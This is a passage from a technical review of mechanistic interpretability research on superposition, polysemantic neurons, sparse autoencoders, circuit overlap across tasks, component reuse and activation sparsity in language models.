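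Directions can overlap less in a space with thousands of dimensions than in one with two. The larger space has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions, and each pair interferes only slightly. The triangles and pentagons that appeared in the toy models may not occur in larger networks, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that they were partly a quirk of the set-up.

### Why neurons respond to unrelated things

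If the triangle's first feature lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate of $h$ is 1 when that feature is active and −0.5 when either of the others is. This one coordinate responds to three unrelated features, so it is polysemantic.

In the residual stream, this partly depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match does not change the model's behavior. The axes matter for neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning features with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues tested this with ten features and five neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

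In a related experiment, many neurons had a large weight from one main feature and small weights from a few others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mix of features. Researchers who look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most could easily conclude that it responds to only one feature.

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three others. The simplest is a rotation. If two neurons store two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the features are perpendicular, so they don't interfere and a change of axes separates them. The other two are features that the model encodes nonlinearly, so that they don't correspond to directions, and representations that the model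 composes without using features. So a polysemantic neuron is good evidence that single neurons are the wrong units, but weaker evidence that the underlying parts overlap.

### Computing with shared neurons

So far the features have only been stored and recovered. A circuit also has to compute, which is harder with shared neurons.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature. Computing this for one feature normally takes two neurons, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With 100 features and 40 neurons, the networks computed useful approximations for more than 40 features, as long as the features were sparse.

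One method the networks learned was to make interference lopsided. For example, a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2)$ and sends half its value to the first output and twice its value to the second. When $x_2 = -1$ and $x_1 = 0$, the neuron's value is 0.5. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives an unwanted 0.25. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the neuron's value is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives an unwanted 4. Another neuron then pushes the second output well below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. The two features can share a neuron only because other parts of the network suppress the interference.

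How many circuits could share a network in this way? *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives an estimate for $T$ small circuits, each $d$ neurons wide, inside a network whose layers are $D$ neurons wide. If at most $z$ circuits are active in any forward pass, the largest number that fits is roughly

$$T_{\max} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{z^2}\,\frac{D^2}{d^2}\right).$$

The tilde means the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. The result also assumes that all neurons in an inactive circuit are at zero, that an inactive circuit doesn't respond to small disturbances, and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. The networks in the proof have only feed-forward layers, with no attention or residual stream.

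A layer of 1,000 neurons could fit 100 circuits that are 10 neurons wide if each circuit had its own neurons. If circuits share neurons, the formula, ignoring the missing factors, gives 10,000 circuits when one is active at a time, 400 when five are, and 100 when ten are, at which point sharing gains nothing. These numbers only illustrate the scaling, in which the advantage of sharing disappears quickly as more circuits run together.

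The construction stores several copies of each circuit neuron among the network's neurons, and any two neurons from different circuits share at most one network neuron. The network reads a value by averaging its copies, so with ten copies, a stray signal from one other circuit is reduced to at most a tenth of its strength. The network also reshuffles the copies at every layer so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

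The number of features that a layer can store without using them grows exponentially with its width, while the number of circuits grows only with the square of its width. An inactive feature adds nothing to the activations, but an inactive circuit's weights are still there, so signals that leak in from active circuits pass through those weights and return as noise in the next layer. This is why the assumption about small disturbances is so important. One of the researchers built a small example by hand and found that getting it to work required details that the mathematics leaves out.

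Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a similar limit by a different argument. They proved that a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most $O(n^2/\log n)$ output features for a class of problems that includes taking the logical AND of many pairs of inputs, even if the network sometimes makes errors. Roughly, specifying which $m$ features a network computes takes about $m \log m$ bits, and a network with $n$ neurons per layer has about $n^2$ weights in which to store them. They also constructed an error-free network that comes close to this limit, assuming that only a fixed number of inputs are active at once. An earlier construction by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, computes fewer features at the same width and needs special layers to correct accumulated errors.

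If exactly one circuit runs at a time, circuits can share neurons without interfering with each other. *Ping pong computation in superposition* divides each layer into blocks of neurons. The input contains the data and a code that selects a pair of blocks. At each step, the code puts a large negative bias on every block in the next layer except the intended one, so the ReLU sets all the others to zero. The data passes back and forth between the two selected blocks, and the weights connecting them do the computation, so each pair of blocks forms a different circuit.

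*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this with 64 circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. Each circuit's matrix has rank one, so it reads along one direction and writes along one direction. The circuits come in groups of eight that start from, or end at, exactly the same neurons. Since only one circuit is active at a time, they function completely separately despite sharing neurons.

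The 64 circuits are still difficult to find. The sum of the eight matrices in a group is also a rank-one matrix, and that sum is necessary whenever any of the eight is. A search for the fewest necessary rank-one pieces would therefore stop at eight polysemantic pieces and miss the 64 circuits. To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues, whose method splits a model's weights into such pieces, also penalise pieces that are needed often.

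These constructions prove that shared circuits are possible, but it is less clear whether training produces them. In 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Computing 50 perfectly and ignoring the other 50 would give an error of 0.0833 per feature, and the trained model did better. But Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to the model's noisy residual stream, which accidentally mixed a little of every input into the target of every output. The network had learned to reproduce part of that mixture. When they removed the mixture from the targets, the advantage vanished. A network already trained on the mixed targets also went straight back to the simpler solution of computing only half the functions when training continued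 on clean targets.

Evidence from other trained networks conflicts. Adler and Shavit say that later work found one of their techniques, which routes inputs to channels reserved for particular outputs, in small networks trained in the ordinary way. But *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a network trained to compute ANDs learned dense circuits, whereas the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights. So even if language models compute in superposition, their circuits may look quite different from those in the proofs.

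### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

If features are directions and few are active at once, they should be recoverable from the activations. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is a standard problem called sparse coding or dictionary learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used this approach to address polysemantic neurons.

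A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to reproduce a model's activation vector $h$ from a longer list of feature activations $f$, most of which are zero:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Its usual loss is

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises total activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature direction. Researchers keep the columns at a fixed length so that training can't reduce the penalty just by making $f$ smaller and the columns longer. Unlike a transcoder, an autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations, not its computation.

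The loss is based on a reasonable guess at what makes a good feature, but minimising it can produce features that the model doesn't use. In the triangle, the vectors for the first two features add up to a vector of length 1 that points directly away from the third. Describing this sum with the two true features takes a total activity of 2, while an autoencoder with a spare column could describe it with a single feature for the pair, at an activity of 1. If the pair occurs often enough, the invented feature gives a lower loss.

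An autoencoder can also merge general features with specific ones. Suppose a model represents a comma as a "punctuation" feature of strength 1 plus a perpendicular "comma" feature of strength 0.5, and represents a full stop in the same way. Describing the comma with its true features takes a total activity of 1.5, while a single direction that combines the two takes only $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$. A small autoencoder may have room for "punctuation" alone. A larger one can lower its loss by learning a separate feature for each mark, and the general feature may then disappear.

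When researchers enlarge the autoencoder, one feature breaks up into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. The number of parts they find therefore depends on the size they choose. Feature splitting can also hide reuse, since a single "punctuation" part that the model uses everywhere would look like several unrelated parts. Bushnaq and colleagues claim that splitting a model's weights into parts causes less feature splitting than transcoders do.

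It is not known how large a sparse autoencoder must be to capture every feature in a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Adler and Shavit, it identified about twelve million interpretable features, and its researchers thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher.

Autoencoders have other limitations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that learned features can themselves be polysemantic, and that following them throughout a model's training takes extra computation. It repeats one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies using ordinary neurons and gets similar results. Neurons are generally harder to interpret than learned features, but the result suggests they can sometimes be good enough for tracing a circuit, even if they respond to other things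 in other texts. The usual summary scores for autoencoders also don't reliably distinguish features that a model learned from those an autoencoder finds in a network with random weights.

### Evidence from language models

The most direct recent evidence of interference comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers used a transcoder to find the model's features, then calculated how strongly each token, position and feature directly affects the others and the output. They call these strengths virtual weights. The 2.9 million parameters determine all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights, so training cannot set each one independently.

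Some of the resulting connections make predictions worse. For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection worsens any prediction it affects, but it usually has very little effect because other parts of the model outweigh it. The researchers estimated how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities, and this one's effect was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from the same token.

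Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. But the helpful virtual weights still outnumbered the parameters in the original model. At least with these features, removing the interference still leaves a large circuit diagram, though the researchers suspect that better features would give a sparser one.

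The same thing seems to happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, where many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Anthropic's researchers suggested that these weights were interference, but had no further evidence. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding such weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph for a single prompt can leave out every connection from an inactive feature. To describe the whole model, researchers would have to work out which of those connections are real.

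The evidence for superposition in production models is still mostly indirect. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) describes these models as in a "strong superposition" regime, but it takes this claim from an earlier study and uses a simplified model for its own analysis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that superposition is an early theory that could turn out to be wrong. It is still the best available explanation for why models seem to have so many more features than neurons, and the tiny transformer shows that the predicted interference occurs in a network trained on real text.

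### What overlap does to the tests for a module

Suppose only the second feature in the triangle is active, and an experimenter ablates the first by removing everything along its direction. Because the two directions overlap, the model then recovers the second feature at 0.75 instead of 1. If the features were perfectly separate parts, ablating the inactive one would leave the output unchanged.

In general, if two directions of length 1 have a dot product of $\epsilon$, removing one reduces the recovered strength of the other by $\epsilon^2$. The reduction is 25% for the triangle but only 1% for a dot product of 0.1, which an experiment could easily miss. In a space with many dimensions, a feature can therefore come very close to passing the test that changing it should leave other abilities intact, while a neuron that carries several strong features would fail badly.

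Small overlaps add up when many features are active. If each active feature has a dot product of 0.1 with the one being read, and the signs are random, four of them typically produce noise of about 0.2, and a hundred produce about 1, which is as large as the signal. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) finds that the width its toy model needs to represent every feature grows in proportion to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. Deliberate interference can do more damage than random noise. Elhage and colleagues found that when superposition formed in their toy models, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes in the input.

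Two parts of a model can be separate in function even if they share every neuron, but the separation is approximate and holds only while few parts are active at the same time. Researchers who ablate two abilities on separate prompts may conclude that the abilities are independent and miss the interference that appears when one prompt requires both.

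## Do different abilities use different parts, and are parts reused?

Researchers who compare many abilities usually use a separate set of prompts for each one. They rank the model's parts by how much each matters for a task, select the highest-ranked parts, and measure how much the selections overlap between tasks. Two large studies published in 2026 did this and seem to disagree. One found largely separate neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning. The other found no distinct set of parts that all language tasks use.

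### Forty-six tasks in six large models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these domains because neuroscientists assign each to a different network in the human brain, although many of the individual tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner.

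Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and need different answers. One arithmetic pair is "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". In one social pair, Ali has just won a competition in the first prompt and just lost it in the second, and the question in both is how Ali feels. Han and colleagues used attribution patching to score every feed-forward neuron only at the last token before the answer. They kept the top 0.1% for each task, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

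To compare two tasks they used the Jaccard index, which other papers call intersection over union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

On average, the index was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. These values are lower than the fraction of each task's neurons that the other task shares. If two sets of $n$ neurons have $k$ in common, the index is $k/(2n-k)$, so two tasks with an index of 12.9% share about 23% of their neurons, and two with an index of 3.0% share about 6%.

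Random sets would overlap far less. A neuron in the first set has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the second, so the expected index is about $0.001/(2-0.001)$, or 0.05%. In the smallest of the six models, each task has 1,311 neurons. Two tasks with that model's average overlap share about 260 neurons if they come from the same domain and about 80 if they don't, while two random sets would share one or two.

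This chance level is somewhat too low, because the important neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers. If both sets fell at random within the same quarter of the neurons, the expected overlap would be 0.2%. For an expected overlap of 3.0%, both sets would have to fall within the same 1.7% of the neurons, which is less than a single layer of the smallest model. Concentration in the same layers therefore explains little of the overlap across domains. The important neurons for each domain are mostly separate, but some matter for more than one domain.

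Han and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based only on the overlaps. The groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### What ablation adds

Attribution patching only estimates effects, so Han and colleagues tested the selected neurons by ablation. For every ordered pair of tasks, they ran the model on the second task but replaced the activations of the first task's top neurons with their values on the alternative version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

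| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

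Formal reasoning supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs, which raises the average to 25.9 points. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two kinds of loss was not statistically significant.

The ablation method matters even more. Substituting activations from the alternative prompt removes the right information and also adds information that favours the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with mean ablation and zero ablation. The within-domain loss for formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 with mean ablation and 6.2 with zero ablation. For physical reasoning, it fell from 14.9 to 1.8 and 3.7, respectively. So the model can do most of the tasks in a domain without the neurons that ranked highest for one of them, and the evidence that those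 neurons are necessary is much weaker than the headline figure suggests.

The small losses in other domains need checking because activation patching misses any neuron that responds the same way to both prompts. So a neuron that the model needs to read any sum could look irrelevant to arithmetic. Zero ablation does not have this weakness, and it still lowered scores on tasks in other domains by no more than 1.3 points on average. The neurons are therefore selective, even though removing them does limited damage.

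In one free-text example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the language neurons to zero, the answer was physically correct but had errors in grammar and word form, whereas setting the physical-reasoning neurons to zero gave a grammatical but physically wrong answer. They had to set the top 5% of neurons to zero, instead of the top 0.1%, to make these effects visible in a single answer.

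### GPT-2 and the controls for word meaning

The four groups may come from the prompts and not from anything the models do with them. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and can do the language tasks but not the others. They counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model answered both correctly, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 scored 77% on language, 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning. The three reasoning scores were below chance because it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts.

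Tasks from the same domain also overlapped more in GPT-2, but the effect was weaker (0.37 standard deviations, compared with at least 0.68 in each large model) and came mainly from the language tasks. Without them, it dropped to 0.17, so GPT-2 showed little sign of a division between the three kinds of reasoning. If the prompts alone produced that division, it should have appeared in GPT-2 too. But GPT-2 is about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models, so this comparison can't separate the effect of being able to do a task from other effects of size.

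Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, so the researchers checked whether this could explain the clusters. They repeated the clustering with four measures of prompt similarity in place of neuron overlap. A sentence-embedding model, which turns each prompt into a vector that reflects its meaning, came closest to recovering the four domains, but it scored only 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. One set of word embeddings scored 0.36, and simple word counts scored 0.12. The input embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.04, which is indistinguishable from chance.

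In a regression, tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than any of the four measures of prompt similarity would predict. The effect of domain was much smaller after controlling for sentence embeddings (a coefficient of 0.14) than for the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47), so some of the overlap probably reflects what the prompts are about.

These controls do less to rule out effects of answer format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples and a one-word answer. Since the scores come from the last token before the answer, a neuron that helps choose between numbers might rank highly on every arithmetic task without contributing to the calculation. However, sums written in digits and sums written in words relied on many of the same neurons, even though their answers use quite different tokens, which suggests that answer format doesn't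 fully explain the overlap.

### Little overlap among language tasks

Hanna and colleagues (final version in *Computational Linguistics*, March 2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks are "formal", meaning they test the form of language: verb agreement, gendered pronouns, words like "ever" that need a negative context, category names ("Roses are a type of"), and plurals of invented words. The five "functional" tasks are the indirect-object task, tracking which object is in which box, recalling the colours of listed objects, choosing a year later than a given one, and naming a country's capital. They also included the reverse of the last task, naming the country for a given capital.

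For each task and model, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of edges, that was 85% faithful to the whole model. These circuits contained, on average, between 0.40% and 4.75% of the model's edges, depending on the task. If the models had a separate network for language, the circuits for formal tasks would overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with those for functional tasks. The median intersection over union was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks, and 0.11 for mixed pairs. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap, the task of comparing years was placed with the grammar tasks, and the task involving category names was placed with a group of functional tasks.

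All of these overlaps are higher than chance. Hanna and colleagues built random circuits that ran from input to output and had a realistic spread of important and unimportant edges. Most of these random circuits overlapped with real circuits by less than 0.02.

The measure is also necessarily low when two circuits differ greatly in size. The pronoun circuit contains 0.40% of the edges on average and the circuit for category names 4.75%, so even if the second contained all of the first, their overlap would be only 0.08. An overlap of 0.15 is moderate, since even very similar tasks don't score much higher. Naming capitals and naming countries overlapped by 0.43, and three versions of the year task, with the numbers presented as dates, prices or a sequence, overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.31.

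Every circuit included all the feed-forward layers, and 69% of the edges common to every circuit connected one feed-forward layer to another. These edges ran through the whole depth of the model, so they were not limited to early processing of the input. Removing them shrank the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap between circuits only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Functional tasks might also overlap with formal ones only because the prompts are in English. To test this, the researchers rewrote the prompts without sentences, turning the year task into "1842 < 18", and ran them on Llama 3 8B. The overlap with formal tasks stayed low but did not disappear.

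### Circuits that can do each other's tasks

Overlap treats every edge in a circuit as equally important. Hanna and colleagues also measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how well the circuit for one task performs another. To test the verb-agreement circuit on pronouns, for example, they calculated its faithfulness as usual, but on pronoun prompts. Suppose the whole model scores 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. If it scores 1 with only the verb-agreement circuit intact, the cross-task faithfulness is $(1+2)/(4+2) = 0.5$.

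A circuit for one formal task typically recovered about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task (median 0.11). The median was 0.14 between functional tasks, and 0.01 and 0.05 for the two directions between formal and functional tasks. The effect is weak, but it matches the expected division between formal and functional tasks better than circuit overlap does. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed a separate group.

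They repeated the analysis with circuits made of whole heads and layers, and again with circuits made of single dimensions of those components' outputs. Overlap still did not reveal a language network, but cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks more clearly than before. These circuits were much larger, around a quarter of the model, so they locate the shared mechanisms less precisely.

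Two circuits can do the same job with few edges in common. The circuits for the ordinary year task and its symbolic version hardly overlapped, yet their cross-task faithfulness was high. The model probably has several routes to the right answer, and different subsets of them are enough. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the formal tasks draw on a loose collection of mechanisms, and that not every task needs all of them. This fits poorly with the idea of a language module that all language tasks would need.

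Cross-task faithfulness is also biased. Some edges push the model away from the right answer, and a circuit found for another task may score well partly because it leaves those edges out.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The Jaccard index and intersection over union are the same measure, so the two studies' results can be compared. Han and colleagues found less overlap between language tasks (an average of 9.9%) than Hanna and colleagues did (a median of 15%), even though Han and colleagues report a separate set of language neurons and Hanna and colleagues doubt there is one. The difference that needs explaining is the larger one, in the overlap between language and everything else, which was 1.0% in the first study and 11% in the second.

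The most obvious difference is the units the studies analyze. An edge in the second study connects whole attention heads or feed-forward layers, so two tasks can both rely on the connection between two feed-forward layers and still use different neurons inside each layer. The first study examines those neurons but leaves out attention heads, so it cannot rule out that language and reasoning share many heads. The finest-grained analysis by Hanna and colleagues does not resolve this, because their "neurons" are single dimensions of a component's output, not neurons inside a feed-forward layer.

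The studies also differ in how much of the ranking they keep. Han and colleagues take a fixed 0.1% of neurons for every task, while Hanna and colleagues add edges until the circuit is faithful enough. Relaxing the first study's threshold makes the domains look much less separate:

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
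| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only part of the increase across domains. At 5%, within-domain overlap is only 1.4 times as high as cross-domain overlap, about the same as the ratio of 0.15 to 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found for formal tasks. The match may be a coincidence, since the units are different, but both results would follow if the parts that matter most for a task were specialised and many less important parts were shared. Ablation shows the same trend. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing the top 5% of neurons for a task lowered scores by an average of 43.0 points within its domain and 16.6 points elsewhere, compared with 18.3 and 2.0 for the top 0.1%, with each domain weighted equally. Hanna and colleagues' results held when they raised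 the required faithfulness to 90%, but selecting edges more strictly would better test this explanation.

The choice of tasks probably explains less. Three of the eight language tasks in the first study test versions of one rule, agreement between words like "this" or "those" and a noun, and nine of the 20 formal-reasoning tasks are arithmetic. Including such similar tasks raises the average overlap within a domain. But the language tasks still overlapped less than the more varied formal tasks in the second study, so this similarity can't be the main reason the studies reached different conclusions about language. Task choice may matter more for the functional tasks. Han and colleagues object that this category combines abilities that the brain handles separately. If they are right, circuits for recalling capitals and comparing years should overlap very little, and the low overlap between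 functional tasks is not evidence against modules. The three functional tasks that require keeping track of people or objects in the prompt overlapped more, at 0.27 on average.

Model size may matter, but there is little evidence that it does. The six larger models show no clear trend. Within-domain overlap was 3.5 times as high as cross-domain overlap in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 times in one of the 32-billion models, 3.5 times in the 70-billion model and 4.3 times in the 123-billion model. Neither study could have detected a change between 8 and 24 billion parameters. The larger models had also been trained to follow instructions, unlike the smaller ones.

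Differences in units and thresholds are the best explanations so far. Testing them properly would mean applying both methods to the same models and prompts, ranking neurons, heads and edges separately, and trying several cutoffs.

### Parts chosen by their activity

A simpler way to find specialised parts is to look for those that are more active on one kind of input than on another. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and measured the activity of each entry in the residual stream after every layer. They called the entries whose activity was most reliably higher on real sentences "language units".

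In all ten models tested, setting the top 1% of language units to zero badly damaged performance on language tasks, while zeroing random units did far less harm. Mistral 7B normally continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but without its language units it produced strings of "fool". Zeroing even 0.125% of the units had a large effect.

Evidence for specialised reasoning units is mixed. To find such units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. Only three of ten models did worse when these units were ablated than when random ones were, especially on difficult mathematics questions. For social reasoning, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps, and found specialised units in four of ten models. The tests used only ten social stories of each kind, one benchmark for each ability, and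 no model above 13 billion parameters, so the failures may reflect these limits more than a lack of specialised units.

Even the language result may have another explanation. Hanna and colleagues point out that some entries of a model's activations are up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Comparing activity is likely to pick out these large entries, and even recording their values imprecisely can ruin a model. Setting them to zero might therefore make the model produce gibberish even if they have no particular role in language.

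Removing the language units found by AlKhamissi and colleagues also damaged other abilities. They say that a model without these units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task put to it in words. But removing the language neurons found by Han and colleagues barely affected reasoning. The two groups mean different things by "language". AlKhamissi's units distinguish real sentences from nonsense, which matters for nearly any prompt, while Han's neurons distinguish singular from plural and make similar choices, which matter much less to a physics problem.

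Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did not choose the abilities in advance. They recorded the activity of feed-forward neurons in three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on a varied set of instructions. An algorithm then divided the neurons and the texts into $K$ matching groups, so that each group of neurons was especially active on its own group of texts. It tries to maximise

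$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \times B,$$

where $\xi$ is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own group and $B$ is the harmonic mean of the group sizes, which penalises very small groups. The algorithm moves neurons one at a time to the group that gives the highest score, does the same for the texts, and repeats this until nothing moves.

The groups made sense to human readers, with labels such as programming, mathematics and writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model with 15 groups, a simple classifier given only each group's average activity identified the category of a new text 82% of the time. Groups from k-means, a standard clustering method, gave 79%, so most of this accuracy does not depend on the new algorithm.

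It is hard to draw conclusions about modularity from these groups, because Yu and colleagues required every neuron to belong to exactly one group. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and that neurons can take part in other functions. The models have no built-in groups, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, where a router chooses among built-in experts. The researchers also chose the number of groups. With $K = 10$, one group covered algorithmic programming, and with $K = 20$ it split into several, including one for analysing and debugging code. The result shows that neurons differ in which topics activate them, which is the easiest test for a module to pass. It does not show that the model needs a group for its topic or can do without that group on other topics.

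### Are parts reused?

Reuse can mean that the same part helps with different tasks. The best-known evidence is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), which compares two circuits in GPT-2 medium, the indirect-object circuit and the circuit for recalling the colour of an object in a list. One task needs a person's name and the other a colour, but in both the model has to pick one of several items in the prompt and repeat it. About 78% of the attention heads in the circuits were common to both tasks. Many of the mechanisms were also the same, which the overlap alone would not show, because a shared head can do something different in each task.

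If two circuits of equal size share 78% of their heads, their intersection over union is 0.64. Hanna and colleagues found a much lower average, 0.27, for these two tasks and the box-tracking task in larger models, but they measured overlap in edges rather than heads. Two circuits can share an edge only if they share the components at both ends, so if they share 78% of their heads, they can share only about 61% of the connections between heads. They may also connect the shared heads differently. The same pair of tasks can therefore have a high overlap in heads and a modest overlap in edges, which would mean that the model reuses parts but combines them differently.

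Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied reuse in a more controlled setting by finding circuits for ten operations on strings of symbols in a transformer. Circuits for similar operations overlapped noticeably and could partly do each other's tasks. The researchers then combined circuits with set operations, such as taking everything in either of two circuits, and the combined circuits could represent more complex abilities than the originals. So the parts can work together outside the circuits where the researchers found them. But the researchers did the combining, so it is harder to tell whether the model itself builds complex operations out of simple ones in this way.

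Csordás and colleagues tested for reuse in a stricter sense, in which a network has one mechanism for each job. For each function, they learned a mask that keeps the weights the function needs and removes the rest. They found that common kinds of neural network generally failed to reuse parts in this sense. In the simplest case, a network learned addition twice, once for each pair of inputs.

Sharing heads between two tasks does not contradict this finding, since a network can share some parts and duplicate others. Unlike a network that receives each pair of numbers through separate inputs, a transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so a head that learns to copy a name can do it anywhere in a text. However, each layer runs only once per forward pass, in a fixed order. If one lookup depends on the result of another, the layer that performed the first has already run. The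 model then needs a second copy of the mechanism in a later layer, or it has to write out the first result and use it in a new pass.

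## How much of the model is used on a single token?

An ordinary transformer uses every weight matrix in every layer to process each token, but many of the multiplications contribute almost nothing to the output. The share of the model that matters for one token depends on whether researchers count neurons, experts or learned pieces of the weight matrices, and on how much error they accept when they leave the rest out.

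### Neurons close to zero

Activation sparsity is the share of a feed-forward layer's neurons that are at or near zero on a given token. It is easy to measure in models that use ReLU because their inactive neurons are exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports sparsity for two models that use squared ReLU. In the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, 92.7% of the activations were zero on average, and no batch of text averaged below 91.8%. In a 162-million-parameter transformer, sparsity started at about 50% and rose quickly to 82% during training. An untrained network would have about 50% sparsity if its neurons received negative inputs as often as positive ones, so sparsity above that level probably comes from training.

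Most recent language models use smoother functions, such as SiLU and GELU, which shrink negative inputs without removing them. SiLU turns −6 into about −0.015. These models also compute two numbers for each neuron and multiply them together:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_d\big((W_u x)\odot\sigma(W_g x)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the smooth function and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Almost no activation in such a layer is exactly zero, so researchers have to decide how small is small enough.

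Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, test how many activations a model needs by removing some and checking whether it still works. On each token, they keep a layer's largest activations by absolute value until these add up to a chosen share of the total, and remove the rest. If six neurons have activations of 5, −3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, their absolute values add up to 10. The first three make up 90% of that, so keeping 90% removes half the activations, a sparsity of 50%. They then look for the model's "critical sparsity", the highest sparsity at which it retains 99% of its accuracy on a set of benchmarks.

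In Gemma 3, critical sparsity was 50% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 59% for the 4-billion, 69% for the 12-billion and 74% for the 27-billion. Larger models generally tolerated more sparsity, with exceptions such as Qwen2.5, whose 32-billion model reached 66% while its 14-billion model reached 72%. Further training can also change critical sparsity, which rose to 84% in the largest Gemma model after instruction tuning.

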